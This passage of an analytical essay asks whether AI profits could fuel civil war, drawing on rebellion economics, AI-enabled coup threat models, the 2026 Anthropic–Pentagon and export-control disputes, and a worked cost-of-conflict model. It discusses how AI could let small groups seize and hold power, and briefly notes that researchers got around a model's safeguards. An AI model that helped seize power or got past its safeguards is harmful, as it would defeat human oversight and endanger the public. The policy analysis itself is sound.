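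*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, lists Oman with Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong for Oman, and it obscures the most useful fact in the comparison: rentier rulers behave very differently depending on what they fear.

If Eibl and Hertog are right, the possibility of revolt protects people whose labour the ruler does not need. Drago and Laine accept their findings but doubt that revolt would protect anyone from an autocrat with advanced AI. They argue that welfare granted to prevent revolt does not change the ruler's incentives, and that the ruler can withdraw it when the danger has passed. They also expect the danger to disappear, because a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every threat early and cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings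 hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same prediction. In the rebel's calculation, p, the chance of winning, would fall almost to zero. Both texts therefore predict something close to the opposite of civil war, with a poor, powerless population and a secure ruler.

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power because they feared riots and strikes. Carvalho (2025) points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that owners without workers have no strikes to fear, and that AI surveillance makes riots easier to prevent. He cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases quelled it. This is evidence that AI can suppress dissent, but it comes from a state that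 was already good at policing and concerns protests rather than armed rebellion.

Carvalho explains more fully than the others where AI rents would come from. One source is what economists call hold-up. Suppose a firm replaces its staff with an AI system that costs $2 million a year to provide and saves $10 million in wages. Once the staff have gone and the firm has rebuilt its operations around the system, the supplier can raise the price to nearly $10 million, and about $8 million of that is rent. Carvalho fears that a few companies, with government backing and loose regulation, could absorb much of the world economy in this way. He concedes that the danger is smaller if AGI is cheap to build.

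He also doubts that governments could tax the new wealth. A family that owns a car factory pays taxes when it sells cars and when it hires cooks and gardeners. If it converts the factory to make robots that serve its own household and farm its own land, it no longer buys or sells much that a government can tax. Countries outside the United States would also have to tax companies based abroad, which is harder. This is hard to reconcile with Drago and Laine's picture of a state that lives comfortably on AI revenue. It also matters for any theory of war, because rebels gain little by capturing a government that cannot tax the wealth. Carvalho says little about war. He warns in his conclusion that without new social institutions AI will lead to "social breakdown and conflict", but he does not model who would fight whom. He uses the economics of conflict to suggest that the rich might expropriate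 everyone else.

### Displaced elites, coups and smaller wars

Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, predicts civil war in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025). The essay relies on Peter Turchin, who studies the collapse of past societies. Turchin thinks states break down when living standards stagnate or fall for most people ("popular immiseration") and far more people want elite positions than society can provide ("elite overproduction"). Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites" who lead the discontented against the government. Heath reports that about 75% of past societies in this situation suffered some kind of political collapse, such as revolution or civil war.

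Automation has so far mostly hurt workers without degrees, who lacked the organisation to do much about it. AGI would also put lawyers, analysts and programmers out of work. They have money and contacts, and would find a ready audience. Heath argues that civil war could follow if they led insurrections and the state tried to suppress them. He thinks liberal democracies are especially exposed because they are less willing than autocracies to purge or imprison rivals. Turchin had already drawn the connection himself in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, where he predicted that generative AI would deliver a "huge destabilizing shock" over the next decade or so, although he expected people to adapt in the long run.

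This grievance explanation has an unusually good answer to Collier's objection that each person would rather let others fight, because counter-elites have the means to organise and a personal reason to do so. But it rests on Turchin's thesis, which the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, rejects as confused and empirically false. Heath could reply that mass automation of professional work would create a surplus elite even if none exists today. However, the 75% figure describes societies already in trouble on both counts, so it doesn't measure how likely AI is to put a country in that position. Heath also doesn't ask whether the same AI would help the state put down the revolt.

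Heath warns that if governments pacify surplus elites with jobs or subsidies, control of the state might become "a prize worth fighting for", as it has in some developing countries. The prize he has in mind is the public payroll. If taxes on AI companies paid for it, his argument would connect to the one about oil, but he does not make that connection.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry most about coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check, and a coup leader could later discard even the allies who had helped. Very few people may also have access to the most capable systems. Only a few organisations develop frontier AI now, and rising costs, government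 centralisation or the use of AI in AI research could reduce the number further.

The profits of AI hardly figure as a motive. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that leaders might only think of seizing power if they saw a clear opportunity, which is very close to the feasibility hypothesis of Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner. The prize is control of the state, and perhaps of other states if one country gets far enough ahead, for as long as the ruler's AI can preserve it. In the rebel's calculation, AI reduces N, the number of people who must be recruited and paid. That helps only insiders who already control the AI systems, so the argument is compatible with Drago and Laine's prediction that popular revolts will fail.

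Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, reverse the causal question and ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers make AI more dangerous. They think such conflicts probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and the risk of war between great powers, for example by drawing those powers in on opposite sides. They are much less sure that these conflicts make humans more likely to lose control of AI, which could happen if a government under attack rushed untested systems into service or used AI to replace officials it had lost. Their probabilities are for the direction of each effect, not its size, and all assume that smaller states and armed groups get capable AI.

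That assumption affects how likely a revolt is to succeed. Drago and Laine imagine the state controlling the drones, but criminal cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues note that armed groups have so far acquired human skill from war zones rather than AI. Even so, weapons that only governments have at first may later spread to other groups.

### From AI rents to war

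Nobody in this literature sets out a complete argument that the profits of AI would cause a civil war. Joined to the older theory, its parts suggest what one would need:

1. Advanced AI earns very large rents, and competition does not wear them away.
2. Those rents go to whoever controls a government, a company or a region, and keep flowing after a violent change of control.
3. An organised group that does not receive them expects to gain more by fighting than by accepting a deal.
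4. The group can find leaders, recruits and money to start with.
5. It has a real chance of winning.
6. The other side fights back for long enough to turn the attempt into a war.

Carvalho argues for the first premise, as do Drago and Laine. All three mostly assume the second, which depends most on AI being like oil.

The third is harder than it looks, because a ruler with enormous rents could share some of them, as the richest oil states do, and most people would presumably prefer a pension to a war. Drago and Laine unintentionally give a reason such a deal might fail. If the ruler can stop paying the pension once AI has made revolt impossible, people who foresee this have a reason to reject the offer and fight while they still can.

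In the fourth premise, Heath's counter-elites would provide the leaders and mass unemployment would provide the recruits. Nobody explains who would pay for the first weapons, which was also a problem for the looting theory of rebellion.

The AI writers disagree with the conclusion most over the fifth premise, and an example shows how much the conclusion depends on it. Suppose 10,000 people in a rich country each give up $50,000 a year for two years to fight, and starting the rebellion costs another $5 million. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the prize must exceed $10.05 billion for rebellion to be worthwhile. If AI has reduced what they could earn to $5,000 a year, the prize need only exceed $1.05 billion. If AI has also cut their chance of winning to one in a thousand, the prize must exceed $105 billion.

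AI rents might be larger than that. For a prize of $1 trillion, the same rebellion would pay unless the chance of winning fell below about one in 10,000. The formula ignores the risk of being killed, and few real recruits would take that risk at such odds. But with a prize that large, Drago and Laine's argument holds only if state power makes uprisings practically hopeless, not just difficult, and would-be rebels know it.

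The sixth premise distinguishes a war from the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. A small group that took over a fully automated army might meet no armed resistance. If several factions each controlled part of that army, or if human units remained loyal to the old government, a coup attempt could turn into a civil war.

Much may therefore depend on which jobs AI replaces first. Drago and Laine expect limits in robotics to delay the automation of physical work, which suggests that many office workers could lose their jobs while armies still consist largely of human soldiers. In that period, many people would give up little income by fighting, and the state would still need troops who might refuse to fire. However, surveillance is mostly office work, so a government could automate it early.

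## The disputes of 2026 and where the comparison fails

In 2026 the US government and AI companies had three public disputes over advanced AI. One was about the terms on which the military could use a model, one was about security, and only the third, about public ownership, was mainly about money. In all three, those involved used contracts, courts, official orders and proposed laws rather than armed force.

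### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that the department asked in autumn 2025 for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

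On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which no American company had received before.

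Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and set aside the designation under one law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks.

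Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November. In the California case, the government's appeal against an earlier injunction was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

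Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years, and it told Lin that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". But the government would not have received any of that lost revenue. It would have gained more by carrying out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, though that would have given the department the use of Claude rather than its profits.

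### The export order

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company responded by switching off both models for everyone. The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed it to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

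This dispute was about security. Anthropic said the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Fable then returned gradually, and Anthropic could release Mythos to American organisations. The government had stopped the income from both models for 18 days without collecting any of it.

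### Public stakes

The third dispute is closer to the economics of oil. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in large AI companies and put the proceeds into a public wealth fund. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders in June that he supported the principle but not a stake of that size. Trump, who was planning to discuss public stakes with AI executives, said "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* criticizes OpenAI for having already promoted public wealth funds in a policy paper. Sanders's spokesman said after the meeting that Altman had not committed to the main points, and Trump had given no details.

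Whether a public stake captures rent depends on what the government pays for it. In 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. A buyer who pays the market price for shares captures little rent, because the price already reflects the profits that investors expect. If a law instead took half of a company without compensation, and the company later made $20 billion a year, the public would get $10 billion a year and enough votes to influence how the company used its models.

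The Oman Observer's *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* (2026), an opinion column, treats both Anthropic disputes as the start of a long struggle over "who actually gets to rule". ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, a think-tank commentary, describes the Pentagon dispute as a state capturing a firm. Both descriptions are plausible, but they reverse the usual story about oil, in which armed groups want control of the state because it receives the revenue. Here, the state already had the power and wanted control over a technology.

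### How long an AI rent lasts

An oil field can earn rent for decades, but an AI model earns it only while customers cannot get something as good for less. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit that period. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

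Suppose a new model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a free model catches up. The company loses $1 billion if its lead lasts three months and makes $3 billion if it lasts seven. Someone who seized the company would get what remained of the lead and would then have to develop the next model.

Rival companies shorten the lead further, and a buyer who can switch quickly between them doesn't have to pay much rent. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and ECAEF notes that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the blacklisting.

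AI rents could still last. If progress speeds up, a three-month lead will mean a larger difference in ability, and customers may pay more for the better model. The *Oman Observer* column raises the possibility that closed models will help build better closed models at an accelerating pace, leaving open ones far behind. Customers who have rebuilt their business around one supplier may be unable to leave, as Carvalho feared. And a downloaded model still needs chips to run, so even if models become cheap, the owners of scarce compute may earn the rent instead.

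For someone hoping to seize a rent and keep it, compute currently looks more promising than any particular model.

### What a looter would get

Stealing model weights differs from stealing diamonds because the owner still has a copy. Weights seem highly lootable because they are a file, but the thief also has to find chips, engineers and customers, and then compete with the original company. If a service costs $2 to provide and sells for $12, the owner's rent is $10. A thief who offers the same service for $6 earns at most $4, and the owner may have to cut its own price, so the theft can destroy much of the rent that made the weights worth stealing.

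A thief who wants to use the model has an easier task than one who wants to sell it. An army or a criminal group would gain from a copy even without making money from it. The Pentagon dispute shows that a supplier may have little control over a model once somebody else is using it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions on the Pentagon by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

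The department still needed the company. It required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months after the ban. The day after the department finalised the designation, one of its officials wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. A stolen copy of Claude would become outdated, and its new owner would have no supplier to improve it.

Compute is more like a deep mine. A data centre is fixed in place and valuable, but it depends on electricity, spare parts and new chips, many of them imported. If an armed group occupied one, the customers would probably move elsewhere and the suppliers would stop deliveries. Oil firms face similar problems, but crude oil can be sold to almost anyone, and a well does not need a new generation of equipment every few years.

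Extortion is more realistic. Rebels in Colombia made money from a pipeline they could never have run, and a group could likewise threaten a data centre or its power lines. Cheap drones would make the threat harder to counter, since ECAEF estimates that one built from commercial parts costs about 1% as much as an interceptor missile. But a large AI company can weaken the threat by moving some of its work to other sites, and the group would still have to withstand a capable police force.

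Data centres also give a region little reason to secede, although separatism was the best-supported link between oil and war. Oil stays under a province whoever governs it, but chips become obsolete within years, and a company that distrusts a new regional government can install their replacements elsewhere.

### Who would pay for a fight

Investors in AI put up money now for a share of profits that may come later. This resembles a booty future, in which a rebel group sells the right to resources it hopes to capture. AI companies and rebel groups can both raise cash on a small chance of a very large prize, long before the prize exists.

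The buyer of a booty future profits only if the seller wins a war, whereas an AI investor normally loses from one. The investor's claim also depends on courts to enforce it. In the California case, the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen despite the designation. Lin replied that the rise reflected the injunction that had restored the company's position. A group that financed a coup by promising shares in captured AI companies would be selling real booty futures, but its buyers would have to believe that the shares would still be worth something afterwards.

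AI money already pays for political contests. ECAEF reports that political groups backed by major AI companies raised more than $125 million for the 2026 US elections, while groups that favour regulation funded opposing candidates. The Tamil Tigers spent perhaps twice that sum each year on their war, so rich Americans could pay for a rebellion of that size. But funding election campaigns is a cheaper way to influence the government, and a rebellion would have to fight the US army.

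### Wages and the cost of fighting

AI most resembles oil in how it divides income. An AI boom, like an oil boom in Colombia, can increase the income that groups fight over without raising most people's wages.

Some signs of this appear in American data. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) in the *International Business Times*. 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

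People can still have a lot to lose by fighting when labour's share of national income falls. If national income grows from $100 to $110 and labour's share falls from 51% to 49.6%, total pay still rises by about 7%, from $51 to $54.56. The rebel's calculation depends on the income a recruit gives up, and most Americans still have a job to give up. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is roughly one worker in 800 over three and a half years, and many of them will have found other work. The count may include cuts that employers would have made anyway, but it would miss any hiring they avoided by using AI.

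The prize may therefore be growing, while people still give up almost as much as before by fighting for it. Mass unemployment would change that, and if it came quickly, there would be little sign of it in these figures beforehand.

### The strength of the state

The United States is far richer than the war-prone countries in most of the price studies, and China is also well above their average. Both have large armies and governments that can reach almost every part of their territory.

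The disputes are evidence of a strong American state. Several federal agencies ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products within hours of Trump's message. Anthropic shut off its best models on the day it announced the export order, although it lost customers as a result. The government obeyed Lin's injunction for more than five months while it fought the case. Each side expected the other to comply with a ruling, so neither had much reason to consider anything more drastic.

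Companies in China have fewer ways to resist the government. ECAEF points out that Chinese law requires major firms to have Communist Party committees, and that companies have no comparably independent courts in which to challenge the state. A struggle over AI revenue in China would more likely take place within the party. It could still become violent if the leadership split and parts of the army took sides, but the studies of oil and rebellion offer little evidence about such a split.

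Fearon's weak-state explanation describes a process that takes decades, so evidence from 2026 alone cannot rule it out. But the US government does not yet depend on AI revenue, because most federal revenue still comes from taxes on people's pay and other income.

### The share of the prize that survives

The original calculation takes for granted that the winner gets the whole prize. For AI it needs another term, s, the share of the prize that survives the fighting. Fighting then pays if

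pRs > Nw + F

For an oil field, s may be close to 1, since most of the oil will still be underground after the war, but it is close to 0 for the law firm whose lawyers leave. A difference in s may be why Ross could link war to oil revenue but not to government revenue in general.

Suppose the prize is worth $300 million, the chance of winning is one in ten, and fighting costs $15 million. If the whole prize survives, the expected winnings are $30 million and fighting pays. If only a fifth survives, they are $6 million, less than the cost of fighting. The break-even value of s, the share of the prize that survives, is 0.5.

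An AI company could easily fall below that. If 70% of its compute survived, 60% of its customers returned, and the loss of engineers halved what it could earn from those customers, s would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. These figures are invented, but s does depend on all three factors, and a loss in any of them lowers it. Delay would also reduce what the winner gets. If the company's model were three months ahead of free models when the war began, after a year of fighting nobody would need to pay for it.

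AI might remove these weaknesses. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, it would matter less if the engineers left, and if AI systems could do soldiers' work, a leader would need fewer recruits. The table uses the same $300 million prize and the earlier example of 10,000 fighters who each give up $1,000 over two years, with start-up costs of $5 million. In the last two rows, AI has cut the number of fighters to 1,000.

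| Case | p | s | Expected prize, pRs | Cost, Nw + F | Does fighting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | 0.1 | 1 | $30 million | $15 million | Yes |
| AI company that needs its staff, suppliers and customers | 0.1 | 0.2 | $6 million | $15 million | No |
| AI replaces most staff and soldiers | 0.1 | 0.8 | $24 million | $6 million | Yes |
| The same, but the defenders have better AI | 0.02 | 0.8 | $4.8 million | $6 million | No |

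Automation would thus make AI more like oil, and possibly more dangerous than oil, because oil has never reduced the number of soldiers a rebellion needs. The advantage would go mainly to insiders, as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. Machines also cost money, so a higher F would offset some of the reduction in N.

The size of the prize could matter more than any of this. In the earlier example of a rebellion in a rich country, fighting cost about $1 billion. If the prize were $1 trillion and the chance of winning one in ten, the expected gain would exceed that cost as long as slightly more than 1% of the prize survived. A low s is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone would fight over the AI companies of 2026, whose lead over free models is a few months, but a weak one if a company or government gains a lasting lead worth trillions. Deterrence would then depend almost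 entirely on p, the chance of winning.

Whoever seized a company that had automated all its office work would still need new chips, which foreign manufacturers could refuse to sell. The company's existing chips would keep working for some years, which might be long enough for a new ruler to reach a deal with the suppliers. If AI and robots could also run chip factories and power plants within the same country, this limit on the new ruler would disappear too.
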